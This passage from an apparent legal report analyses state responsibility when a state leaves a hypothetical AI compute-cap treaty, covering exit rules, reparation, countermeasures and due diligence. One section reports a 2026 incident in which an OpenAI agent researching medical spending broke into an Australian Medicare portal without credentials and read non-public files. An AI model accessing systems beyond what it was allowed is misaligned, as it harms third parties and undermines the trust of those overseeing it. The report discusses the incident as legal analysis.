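Under Article 70, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty, but its withdrawal does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before the exit took effect. Suppose the treaty required each party to pay a share of the inspectors' costs, and B had not paid its share for 2030. B would still owe that money in 2031, but it would owe nothing towards the 2031 inspections. Both parts of the rule apply unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise.

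A state also remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left. Diplomats often cite Article 70 for this rule, but strictly it comes from the law of responsibility. In its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the International Law Commission explained that its article on the consequences of termination did not address responsibility, a question it had reserved. In its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), it concluded that once a state has become responsible for a wrongful act, it remains responsible even if the obligation later ends. So A can rely on the rule even if one of the two states never joined the Vienna Convention, which the United States, for instance, has not ratified.

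Nauru used this rule against Australia, which had helped to administer the island under a United Nations trusteeship agreement. The agreement ended when Nauru became independent in 1968. About two decades later, Nauru brought a claim for breaches of the agreement, and Australia objected that the claim came too late. The International Court of Justice rejected the objection in 1992, and the two states settled the following year, before the Court could rule on the merits. A discovers B's secret run only eight months after it took place, so the delay is unlikely to bar A's claim.

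The Security Council applied the same rule to the NPT in 2009, affirming in paragraph 17 of Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible under international law for violations it committed before withdrawing. The treaty's members agreed at their 2010 review conference, and Joyner regards the point as a simple application of settled law. Twelve governments, among them Australia, Germany and Nigeria, repeated the rule in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022). They also accepted that the treaty no longer binds a state that has met all the exit requirements. That concession carries some weight because these governments were looking for ways to make withdrawal less damaging.

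### Case 1: a run above the cap after a proper exit

B started its run on 2 January 2031, when the treaty no longer bound it. Under Article 13 of the Articles, the run breaches no treaty duty, whatever its size or B's motive for leaving. The same is true of the run in Case 4.

A might argue that B's preparations breached the treaty. B must have spent part of 2030 collecting data and testing code for a run it could not yet lawfully start. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, Czechoslovakia spent about a year building works on its own territory that would let it divert the Danube. The International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia committed a breach only when it dammed the river, because until then it could still have abandoned the diversion. B could likewise have called off its run at any time before 2 January.

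Some national legal systems allow a party to sue as soon as the other side announces that it will not perform a contract. The International Law Commission found no apparent equivalent in international law, although the Vienna Convention treats an unauthorised repudiation of a treaty as a material breach. The exit clause allowed B's notice, so the notice was not an unauthorised repudiation. To have a breach to answer, A would need a treaty that bans the preparations themselves. The MIRI draft partly does this by restricting research and prohibiting chip clusters larger than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

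A run that straddles the exit date is harder to judge. Suppose B had started in mid-December 2030, passed the cap within days and continued into January. Under Article 14, a continuing breach lasts only while the obligation is in force, so this one would have ended at midnight on 31 December even though the run continued. Or suppose B had started all 100,000 chips at 11 p.m. on 31 December. On the report's earlier assumptions, they would have needed almost three hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, so B would have passed the cap after leaving the treaty. B would still have breached a treaty that bans *starting* a run planned to exceed the cap, but probably not one that bans only exceeding it.

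### Whether nuclear safeguards outlast the NPT

A could argue that even if the cap has gone, some duty connected with it survives as an "obligation or legal situation" under Article 70. Lawyers have debated this question about nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT accepts safeguards in a separate agreement with the IAEA.

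Antonio Perez, in a 1994 article, and John Carlson, in a 2009 research paper, argued that at least some safeguards duties survive a state's withdrawal from the NPT. Carlson argued that the Vienna Convention does not free a state from obligations that accrued before it left. Joyner says this misstates the law. He points out that, under its Article 26, the standard safeguards agreement lasts only while the state is a party to the NPT. After that, no safeguards duty is left to breach, and he describes the result as a clean break between the state and the IAEA.

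Joyner is a little hard on Carlson, whose sentence is close to the second part of Article 70. Their real disagreement is about which obligations had already accrued. A state that owes the IAEA a report for last year may well still owe it, but admitting inspectors next year looks like further performance of the agreement, from which Article 70 releases the state. This point is hard to escape because Article 26 sets an end date for the safeguards agreement. Carlson would have had a better argument if the agreement had no such end date.

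States often receive nuclear technology and material because they belong to the NPT, and some lawyers think a state that leaves must dismantle or return them. Joyner cites Dieter Fleck's *State responsibility consequences of termination of or withdrawal from non-proliferation treaties* (2012) in connection with this view, which he rejects. He instead reads Article 70 as protecting the rights the state acquired as a member. But he accepts that a supply agreement with its own conditions continues on its own terms.

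The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative was less permissive and proposed that material and equipment acquired before withdrawal "should remain under safeguards". But it also encouraged exporting states to require buyers to agree in advance to return such items on request if they withdraw. A supplier has little reason to negotiate for a right that general law already provides, so this advice fits Joyner's reading better than Fleck's.

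If B bought its 100,000 chips under exports that A allowed because B was a member, B would probably keep them after it left. Inspectors would have to leave unless some other agreement let them stay. If the treaty had given its governing body a power to disable members' chips, that power would probably lapse too, because it is a standing arrangement for supervising members and is hard to describe as a right the parties had already acquired by performing the treaty. A supply agreement that let the seller disable the chips after an exit would help A much more than an argument from Article 70.

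### Survival clauses

Article 70 is only a default rule, so states can write a survival clause, which keeps some duties in force after a state leaves the treaty. Two existing clauses show how much the effect depends on the wording.

Under Article 58(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, a departing state is not released from its obligations for acts it performed before its departure took effect. Russia ceased to be a party on 16 September 2022, after its expulsion from the Council of Europe, and the European Court of Human Rights has continued to decide cases about what Russia did before that date. The Convention does not cover Russia's conduct since then. A clause like this would help A in Case 2, mainly by keeping a court available, but not in Case 1.

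A state can breach the Energy Charter Treaty years after withdrawing from it. The treaty protects foreign investments in energy, and under Article 47(3), investments that already existed when a state's exit took effect remain protected for another 20 years. Italy's exit took effect on 1 January 2016, and the British oil company Rockhopper still brought a claim against Italy in 2017.

An AI treaty could include a similar clause, under which the training cap would still bind a departing state for, say, five years on all chips it held the day it left. B's run in Case 1 would then breach a duty in force at the time. This would work like a much longer notice period, except that B would lose its vote and the other benefits of membership during those years. Governments might hesitate to join on those terms, particularly if they fear that a rival outside the treaty will catch up.

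The MIRI draft has no such clause for its cap. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that states which withdraw "forgo the right to AI infrastructure", but the text doesn't forbid a state that has left to buy new chips. (Article XV(4) preserves other states' power to act against it, which is a different thing from a duty on the state itself.)

The notes also mention stronger devices that the draft does not adopt. The United States and China could install killswitches in each other's clusters, or require chips to obtain regular approval from several states. Those states could then withhold approval if the owner's government withdrew. Either device would need a survival clause. Without one, the consent that makes a shutdown lawful would end on the day of exit, just when the other states would want to shut the chips down.

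### A duty to surrender chips before leaving

Article XV(3) of the MIRI draft offers another route, because it requires a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters during the notice period. B's 100,000 chips would far exceed the draft's threshold of 16 H100s or their equivalent. The scenario's treaty has no such clause, but suppose it did, and that B kept its chips but otherwise behaved as in Case 1.

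B's refusal would be a breach committed before exit. The draft requires the surrender during the 12 months and sets no earlier deadline, so B could argue that it had until the end of 31 December 2030 to comply and owed nothing after that. That argument should fail, because the period ends while the treaty still binds B. But A would do better to rely on the duty to cooperate, which applies throughout the year, and on the first occasion when B turned the inspectors away. Drafters could avoid the problem by requiring surrender by the ninth month.

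The online version of the clause, *Article XV*, is even looser because it puts the duty to remove the chips in a separate paragraph, which does not repeat that the state must do so within the notice period. B could then argue that no deadline had passed before its exit released B from the duty.

A's possible demands after 1 January 2031 depend on how one reads the *Rainbow Warrior* award. After French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour, France agreed with New Zealand to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years. France let them leave early and did not send them back. The three years had run out by the time the arbitrators ruled. They held that a state has to cease a wrongful act only if the act is continuing and the rule it breaches is still in force. France therefore no longer had to return the agents, although it remained responsible for having let them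 go.

B would say that the duty to surrender its chips had expired in the same way. A could accept that and claim reparation instead. In the *Factory at Chorzów* case of 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must as far as possible restore the situation that would probably have existed without the wrongful act. Sending the agents back would have restored nothing, because they would have been free by 1990 even if France had kept its promise. B, however, would have entered 2031 without its chips if it had kept its promise, so full reparation arguably requires B to surrender them.

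No tribunal has decided such a case, and B could fairly object that A was presenting an expired duty as a new one. Still, a clause like Article XV(3) would give A a prior wrongful act to answer in Case 1 and a claim to the chips, neither of which it has under the scenario's treaty. The claim would cover only chips that B held during the notice period.

### Case 2: what B still owes for the secret run

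B's secret run in June 2030 was a wrongful act because the cap still bound B at the time, and B's later exit did not erase that wrong. Unlike in Case 1, A therefore has a prior wrong to respond to, but how it may respond depends on what B still owes.

B has no continuing act to stop under Article 30, because the secret run finished in June. B still has the resulting model, but under Article 14 an act is not a continuing breach merely because its effects last. The International Law Commission gives the example of torture, whose victim may suffer long after the breach is over. If the treaty had also banned keeping or using such a model, the breach would have continued, but only until 1 January 2031.

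Article 30 also allows an injured state to seek assurances that the breach will not happen again, if the circumstances require them. These too are available only while the obligation is in force. B no longer has a duty to respect the cap, so A cannot insist that B promise to respect it in future.

B must still make full reparation under Article 31 for the injury it caused, even if nobody lost any money. The commentary mentions treaties that limit fishing or emissions, where the harm from any one breach may be distant or uncertain. Such a breach nonetheless infringes the other party's right to performance, and a cap on AI training is the same sort of commitment.

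Deleting the model would be the most direct remedy. Article 35 requires restitution, restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless that is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. B would have to erase every copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A could not easily check that B had done so, and B's engineers would keep whatever they had learned.

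B might also argue that deletion is pointless because, after its exit, it could lawfully train a replacement in little more than a day. But if the model is that easy to replace, deleting it is no great burden, so B cannot rely on the exception in Article 35. B's real gain from the secret run was a lead of about six months, and deletion in 2031 would not undo whatever B had done with the model in that time.

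A would have a more valuable claim if B had used the secret model to build the new one, perhaps by having it write training data for the January run. Part of the new system would then be a product of the breach. A would have to show that the link was real and not too remote, and B would reply that it could have produced the same data lawfully a few days later. If A succeeded, it could ask B to remove what came from the secret model, but not to keep the new system under 10^24 FLOP.

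Compensation is harder to obtain because A must show a loss measurable in money. It might point to contracts that its companies lost to competitors using B's model, but a tribunal could well find such losses too indirect. The cost of A's investigation would be easier to prove but small compared with the value of the chips A wants to disable.

B could also give satisfaction by admitting the breach and expressing regret. In *Rainbow Warrior*, the arbitrators treated their public finding against France as appropriate satisfaction. An admission would end the argument over whether the run took place and would give other governments reason to be cautious in dealing with B. Satisfaction may be the most realistic remedy for A, but it would not reduce B's computing power.

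Writers on nuclear treaties have long doubted that reparation is much use in arms control. Happold (2012), in *The ‘Injured State’ in Case of Breach of a Non-Proliferation Treaty*, accepts that the ordinary law of responsibility applies to these treaties but thinks the duty to make reparation matters little for them in most cases. Joyner agrees, and finds it difficult even to identify which states are injured and what would repair the injury. He adds that no state has clearly violated the NPT and then left it, so nobody has tried to work out the remedy in practice. Even North Korea, he says, arguably broke only its safeguards agreement.

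Their doubts apply with some force to AI. A state can ship plutonium abroad and let inspectors weigh it, but a model fits on a few drives, and someone can copy it without anything going missing. The secret run at least has an identifiable product, so A can specify exactly what it wants deleted.

### Why the old breach cannot stop the new run

A cannot use the secret run to justify countermeasures aimed at shutting down the January one. Under Article 49(1), A may take countermeasures only to induce B to stop a wrongful act or repair it. The breach ended in June 2030, so B has nothing left to stop, and repairing it does not require B to stay under the cap in 2031.

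The limit comes from the purpose of countermeasures, which *Countermeasures* describes as a way to achieve compliance, not a form of punishment. In 2005 a WTO panel in a dispute over Mexico's tax on soft drinks noted that Article 49 refers to inducing compliance and does not mention enforcement. If A disabled B's chips because B had cheated once and could no longer be trusted, A would be punishing past cheating or guarding against future cheating, and Article 49 does not cover either purpose.

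The object of the shutdown is what counts, even if A privately cares only about the January run. The best evidence of that object is what A demands and what would persuade it to switch the chips back on. If A demands that B delete the secret model and admit the breach, and restores the chips once B has done both, it can reasonably claim to be seeking reparation, even though the shutdown also interrupts a lawful run. If A demands in its letter that B stop training above the cap, it is trying to enforce a duty that B no longer owes.

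B can exploit this by deleting the model, admitting what it did and paying for A's investigation. A would then have no reparation left to seek, and B could resume its 10^25 FLOP run the same day. A government that cares mainly about the new system should expect B to do this.

A also cannot claim that it is limiting the damage from the secret run. Slovakia made a similar argument in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, saying that the diversion of the Danube had mitigated the harm caused when Hungary abandoned their joint project. The International Court of Justice answered that an injured state that fails to limit its losses may recover less compensation, but that this principle could not justify an otherwise wrongful act.

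In Case 3, A can demand more until 1 January 2031, because the cap binds B until then. If B seems ready to start further runs in 2030, A can insist that it stop and give assurances. From 1 January 2031, A can claim only reparation for the February run.

### Proving the secret run

A needs to be right about the facts before it does anything to B's chips, because an honest mistake would not excuse it. If there was no secret run, A would have to restore the chips and make reparation, and B could take countermeasures against A.

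A could owe B a very large sum if an error permanently ruined B's chips, even before paying for lost work. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion.

A has to prove that the run took place while the treaty bound B, that it exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and that it was B's act. The size of the violation makes this easier to prove. On the report's earlier assumptions, 20,000 chips would have passed the cap after about 14 hours, so A does not have to prove the whole six-day run. Even if A's estimate of the compute used were five times too high, the run would still have been twice the limit.

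No single kind of evidence is likely to be enough. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would use about 14 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images or grid records might reveal that load, but chips also use power when answering users' questions, so neither would show whether B was training anything. A leaked copy of the model would reveal how many parameters it has (the adjustable numbers inside it) but not how much data B trained it on, and the computation depends on both. Dated training logs would supply the missing figure if A could show they were genuine. The most useful witness would be an engineer who worked on the run and could explain the logs and say who ordered it. If a private company carried out the run, A would also have to link the company to the government or show that the treaty required B to prevent such runs.

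In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice made some allowance for a state in A's position. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court recognised that a victim often cannot get direct proof of what happens on another state's territory. It therefore let the victim use circumstantial evidence more freely, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

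That is still demanding, as the United States found in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. It blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship, and showed that other mines in the area carried serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A may have to meet the same standard with evidence from spies whom it does not want to expose in court.

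The treaty could have supplied better evidence while B was a member. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, parties must not deliberately conceal their activities from one another's satellites and other remote surveillance. A party suspected of a violation has five days to provide clarification. If the Executive Council agrees by consensus to a challenge inspection, that party must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

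In Case 2, A learns of the run in February 2031, when B no longer has to answer questions or admit inspectors. A can still offer asylum to an engineer, but it has lost the inspections that might have confirmed the engineer's story. A modest survival clause would address this by requiring a departing state to keep its computing records and admit inspectors for two or three years after leaving, solely to settle claims about what it did as a member. States would probably accept that more readily than a cap that still bound them after they left.

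## Wrongful acts under rules outside the treaty

B's exit released it only from duties it owed because of the treaty. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws must still perform any obligation international law imposes on it independently of the treaty, even if the treaty contained the same rule. Most of these obligations are customary, and a state cannot leave custom by giving notice. If custom forbids what B did in 2031, A has a wrongful act to answer without relying on the treaty.

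No customary rule caps a training run at 10^24 FLOP. State A would have to rely on the older and vaguer duty of every state to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The duty grew out of a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes crossed the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The word "permit" mattered because a private company owned the smelter. The injury had to be serious, and the complaining state had to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

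The International Court of Justice stated the duty more broadly in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. It never established who had laid the mines that damaged the British warships, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and was responsible for failing to warn the ships. The Court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". That rule covers far more than fumes, but it applies only if the state knows about the acts.

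The modern standard comes from the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, in which Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. It called this an obligation of due diligence, or reasonable care. The state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance. It breaches this obligation if it lets a risky project go ahead without first assessing the likely effects across the border.

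A state can meet its duty of due diligence even when its efforts fail. If it has sound laws and active inspectors, it has not breached the duty merely because one determined offender got past them. A state that never enforces the same laws may well be in breach.

### What the 2025 climate opinion added

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice drew these cases together in an advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly. The opinion does not bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case, but the judges adopted its formal conclusions unanimously, and several passages would help a state in A's position.

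The Court held that the duty to prevent environmental harm arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even before any harm occurs. Probability and severity count together, so a small chance of disaster can call for as much care as a large chance of something milder. A state may not use incomplete science as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger. It may also have to assess the risk, and to notify and consult the states that might be harmed.

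The Court also confirmed that customary international law binds states outside the climate treaties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) connected this finding to withdrawals such as the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The Court held that a state outside those treaties that does not cooperate with the treaty members in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with custom.

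A might try to put the same burden on B. B would answer that nearly every state has joined the main climate convention, and that decades of practice under it have helped to define what custom requires. A recent AI treaty with a few members has no such history. A can make the more modest argument that the cap is evidence of what a group of careful governments thought necessary, because the Court accepts that international standards, including non-binding ones, help to show what due diligence requires. B can dispute that evidence, particularly if most states never accepted the cap.

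### Whether the duty covers harm from AI

*Corfu Channel* supports including AI because, although the case concerned explosives in a shipping lane, its rule covers other states' rights in general. The Court cited it in the climate opinion as one source of the environmental duty. That duty would apply directly if an AI system in B caused a chemical spill in A, because it does not depend on what kind of machine caused the spill.

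Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go much further, arguing that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that the precautionary principle, under which governments should not delay preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, has become a general principle of international law. They also argue that the human right to life requires states to act against threats to life as well as to refrain from killing. In their view, the two together oblige states to regulate AI even though experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

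In its climate opinion a few months later, the Court gave precaution a smaller role, describing it as a guide to how much care a state must take under an existing duty. On that view, precaution cannot supply the missing duty for AI. The right to life might, but courts disagree about how far a state owes human rights duties to people abroad, which here means A's population. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, B would only have to regulate dangerous AI, which it could try to do without keeping to the treaty's cap.

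B can also point out that the Court was writing about the environment throughout and relied on climate science that it considered beyond dispute. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens human survival. Tran (2026) also finds, in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, that basic questions of attribution and liability for cross-border AI harm still lack adequate theory and institutions.

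Much of the disagreement is about whether A may combine two lines of cases. *Corfu Channel* covers harm of any kind but requires knowledge of acts that violate another state's rights. The environmental cases apply as soon as there is a risk of harm, but only to the environment. If someone in B is using AI to attack A, *Corfu Channel* is enough. If B is only training a powerful system, A needs a rule that covers any kind of harm and applies at the stage of risk, and the Court has not yet combined the two lines of cases to create one.

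### Whether creating a risk is enough

Even if a tribunal accepts that the duty covers AI, A must still show when B breaches it. Article 14(3) of the Articles favours B because it provides that a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The Court applied the same idea to genocide in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007. It held that a state must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk of genocide, but can be held responsible for failing to prevent it only if genocide takes place.

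Earlier environmental judgments seemed to follow a similar pattern. In *Pulp Mills* the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties towards Argentina, but it did not find a breach of the duty to prevent pollution because harm had not been proved. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, thinks the 2025 opinion ends this separation between procedural duties and the duty of prevention. The Court stated there that a wrongful act makes a state responsible whether or not it causes harm, and that proof of causation matters when the injured state seeks reparation for damage. Brunnée concludes that failing to assess the risk could itself breach the duty of prevention. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, also takes the view that harm is not an element of the wrongful act.

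Article 14(3) and the climate opinion are compatible if they deal with different kinds of duty. A state with a duty to prevent a gas explosion breaches it when the explosion happens, but a state with a duty to inspect its gas pipes breaches it when it skips an inspection, whether or not there is an explosion. Brunnée reads the customary duty as including a duty of the second kind, and that seems the better reading of what the Court wrote.

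But the Court did not have to apply this view to a case of pure risk, because it found that greenhouse gases were already causing significant harm. B could fairly argue that a sentence about climate change does not settle the law for a technology that has harmed nobody, when experts disagree about whether it will. A has a stronger claim if it complains that B failed to assess the danger or consult anyone, because *Pulp Mills* already supported treating such failures as breaches in their own right.

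### Due diligence in cyberspace

States have argued for years over the closely related question of whether a government must stop others from using computers on its territory to attack foreign systems. CCDCOE's *Cyber countermeasures against an enabling State*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects national positions on whether due diligence is a binding duty in this field.

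| Position on due diligence in cyberspace | States |
|---|---|
| It is a binding duty | Australia, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland |
| State practice has not established it as a binding duty | Israel, United Kingdom |
| The question is unsettled or under study | Canada, New Zealand |

The sceptics mostly rely on states' own wording. In 2015 a UN group of government experts wrote that states "should" not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and listed this among voluntary norms. The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that states would hardly have called the norm non-binding if they regarded it as law. Israel wrote in 2020 that it saw states cooperating voluntarily, not out of a sense of legal obligation. Canada, however, said in 2022 that the voluntary norm does not rule out a binding one.

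Supporters answer that *Corfu Channel* already binds every state and that nobody has explained why computers should be exempt. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial restatement of international law for cyber operations, reports that its experts unanimously took this view. That view is more convincing, though A should not treat the point as settled. CCDCOE's examples include neither the United States nor China, the two states that would lead the coalition in the MIRI draft.

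Even the supporters accept a fairly narrow duty. CCDCOE treats it as a duty to act against a harmful operation, and denies that it is a duty of prevention. The complaining state must show all of the following:

- The operation violated its rights.
- Someone carried it out from or through the other state's territory.
- It would have been unlawful if that state had done it itself.
- It had serious adverse consequences.
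- That state knew of it, or should have known.
- That state did not take the feasible measures that could have stopped it.

This test suits an attack in progress much better than a training run. Before invoking it, A should also check its own published position, because a government that has denied the duty for years will find it awkward to disable another state's chips to enforce that duty.

### When a company's act becomes the state's

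A company's attack is not automatically the act of the state where the company has its offices, and the direction or control that Article 8 of the Articles requires is hard to prove. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice examined American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) recounts that the Court required "effective control" over the conduct itself, and that financing, organising and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets and planning its operation as a whole, did not meet that standard. If B subsidised the company or sold it computing time, that support would fall well short of effective control.

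The company's use of an autonomous system does not change the test. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* makes this point about systems deployed by a state organ. The organ's acts are the state's whether a person or a program carried out each step. For a private company, A would still have to show direction or control by B.

A will usually do better to complain about what B's government failed to do. In the *Tehran* hostages case of 1980, the militants' seizure of the American embassy was not at first Iran's act, but Iran was responsible because its authorities had done nothing to protect the building. The militants' conduct became Iran's own only later, when Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation. In the climate opinion, the Court applied the same reasoning to private emitters of greenhouse gases, explaining that if the wrong is the government's own failure to regulate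 them, there is no need to attribute their conduct to the state.

In 2022, two criminal groups based in Russia attacked Costa Rica's government with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and doctors could not open their patients' records. In *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, Dias (2024) considers that if the groups acted alone, states with influence over them could still be responsible for failing to prevent the attacks. If so, Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures against those states.

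### An OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

A June 2026 incident shows how little a government may have to base a claim on when a foreign company's AI enters its systems. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had asked an unreleased AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June, American time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It got the server to run its instructions without an account or password, read public and non-public files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

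OpenAI knew of the access by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that receives security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, described its impact as relatively minor (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government set up a task force and began to consider whether the access had broken Australian law (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). On 6 October, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

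In this coverage, Australian ministers complain about the company, and none of them accuses the United States of breaching a duty to Australia. Neither outlet reports that any other government framed the incident as a question of state responsibility.

Australia would have had a weak claim, even though it is one of the states that consider due diligence binding in cyberspace. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and nothing in the reports suggests that American officials directed the agent. They could hardly have stopped an intrusion that OpenAI itself noticed only weeks later. Marles's description would also make it difficult to show serious adverse consequences. (Australia's silence proves little about the law, since close allies often prefer not to accuse each other.)

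A second incident might be judged differently. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. A government that reads such reports learns that companies on its territory run agents capable of breaking into foreign systems. It may still not know about the next intrusion in advance, but it will find it harder to explain why it never introduced any rules.

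### Case 4: the attack on A's hospitals

Nothing in the scenario shows that B ordered the company's attack. If B did, the attack would be B's own act under Article 8. Without proof of an order, A should rely on B's failure to stop the company.

Suppose the attacks begin on 1 March 2031, and hospitals lose access to patients' records and cancel operations. On 3 March A gives B the company's name and the addresses of the servers it is using. On 10 March the attacks are still going on, and B has not replied or acted. B can no longer plausibly deny knowledge, the consequences are serious, and the company is within reach of B's police. The attacks would have been unlawful if B had carried them out itself. B's breach begins once it has had a reasonable time to act on the 3 March warning. With hospitals under attack, that is probably hours or a few days.

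CCDCOE reaches the same result in a hypothetical case where hackers cause a fatal air crash by interfering with air traffic control. The state they operate from ignores a request for help and argues that its own law bars it from touching privately owned computers. This defense fails because a state cannot rely on its domestic law to excuse a breach of international law. CCDCOE treats the inaction as a continuing wrongful act for as long as the state takes no steps against the attacks.

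B's most serious defence is that due diligence does not bind states in cyberspace. A tribunal might accept this, but it would have to explain why B must warn ships about mines but may ignore an attack on hospitals that its police could easily stop. *Corfu Channel* makes A's position stronger. B's failure to stop the company in Case 4 is therefore a wrongful act, provided A can show that its warnings reached B and were specific enough to act on.

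The case would be much weaker if the attack had lasted a single night and ended before A's first warning. A would then have to show that B should have known about the attack without a warning, for example because the company had attacked foreign hospitals before.

The wrong also limits what A can demand. B must stop the attacks, which may mean cutting off the company's access to the system, and it must make reparation for its own failure. B does not have to give up the system or stop training other systems. If the company runs the system on the government's chips, B can stop the attacks almost at once and will have little excuse for waiting.

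### Why a feared breach is not enough

In Case 1, no attack has occurred, but A fears what B's new system may do and wants to disable the chips before the run finishes. Article 49 does not allow this, because a state is not responsible for an act it has not yet committed, and B has nothing yet to stop or repair.

The rule is also practical, because a tribunal can later check whether an alleged breach took place, but nobody can check a prediction in the same way once the shutdown has prevented B from proving it right or wrong. If a prediction were enough, B could also take countermeasures against A, whose power to switch off foreign chips is alarming in itself. A cannot rely on urgency, because Article 52's exception for urgent countermeasures relaxes the procedure but still requires a wrongful act. Necessity and self-defence are separate doctrines with their own conditions.

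A's best answer is that B is already breaching the duty of due diligence if it is preparing a dangerous run without proper care. The shutdown would then respond to a present breach rather than a predicted one, even though the harm lies in the future. The climate opinion supports this argument, since the Court held that the duty arises with the risk and that responsibility does not depend on harm.

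The argument works only if A demands no more than the duty requires. B's wrongful act would be its carelessness, and the run itself would still be lawful. A could demand that B assess the danger, secure the system against theft, test it before use and consult the states at risk. Once B did these things, A would have to end its countermeasures. To demand that B give up the run entirely, A would have to show that no available precaution would make it acceptably safe, which amounts to proving the most disputed claim in the field. Kreuzer gives countermeasures only a limited role in enforcing the duty to prevent harm.

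The size of B's run does not prove carelessness either. At 10^25 FLOP, it is only about three times as large as the run that produced DeepSeek's V3, and no state seems to have called that run a breach of international law. B's run could still be dangerous, because better training methods may well get far more out of the same computation by 2031. To show carelessness, A needs evidence about this particular system and how B is handling it.

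### What would bring Case 1 under the same rule

To find a wrongful act in Case 1, A would have to establish five things:

1. The customary duty covers risks from AI outside the environmental field.
2. B's run creates a risk of significant harm to A, judged by what the system is likely to be able to do and how B will use it.
3. B left out precautions that were reasonably available to it, such as an assessment, security for the model's weights or consultation with A.
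4. A state breaches the duty when it fails to take care, even if no harm follows.
5. The failure is B's own, either because a government body is carrying out the run or because B neglected to regulate the company that is.

The first and fourth are questions of law, on which A has respectable arguments but no decision directly in its favour. The fifth should be easy to show, because the scenario treats the run as B's own act. A would need to put most of its effort into proving the second and third. If B's engineers had warned their government that earlier versions of the system broke into outside networks during tests, and B went ahead without a risk assessment or any way to contain the new version, A could point to a known danger and specific omissions. A general fear of advanced AI, even one that many experts share, would not be enough.

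A should prepare this case during the notice period, while the cap still binds B. It should ask B in writing what B plans to train, what risks it has identified and what safeguards it will use, and should offer to consult. If B refuses to answer, A has evidence of a procedural failure, which is much easier to prove than the danger itself. If B produces a credible assessment and sensible safeguards, A loses most of its claim, however dangerous it still thinks the run is. Case 1 as described includes no warnings from engineers, no refusal to consult and no missing safeguards, so on those facts there is no wrongful act.

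## Who may respond, and what notice they must give

Cases 2, 3 and 4 each contain a wrongful act, but only an injured state is clearly entitled to answer it with countermeasures, and it must normally make a demand and give notice first. Both conditions are a problem here because the state able to switch off B's chips may not be the one B wronged, and a training run can finish while the two governments are still corresponding.

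### Which states a breach injures

Any state may protest at a breach or urge B to stop. In its commentary on Article 42, the International Law Commission (2007) explained that a protesting state needs no special title, because an informal protest makes no legal claim. A state that wants compensation, or wants to take countermeasures, does need one. Under Article 42 a breach injures a state in three situations:

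- B owed the obligation to that state individually, as under a two-party treaty. Some duties under larger treaties and under custom work the same way. Every state must protect foreign embassies, but it owes the protection of each embassy to the state that sent the diplomats.
- B owed the obligation to a group of states, or to all states, and the breach specially affects that one. If a ship pollutes the high seas, for example, the oil may wash up on the beaches of only one or two countries.
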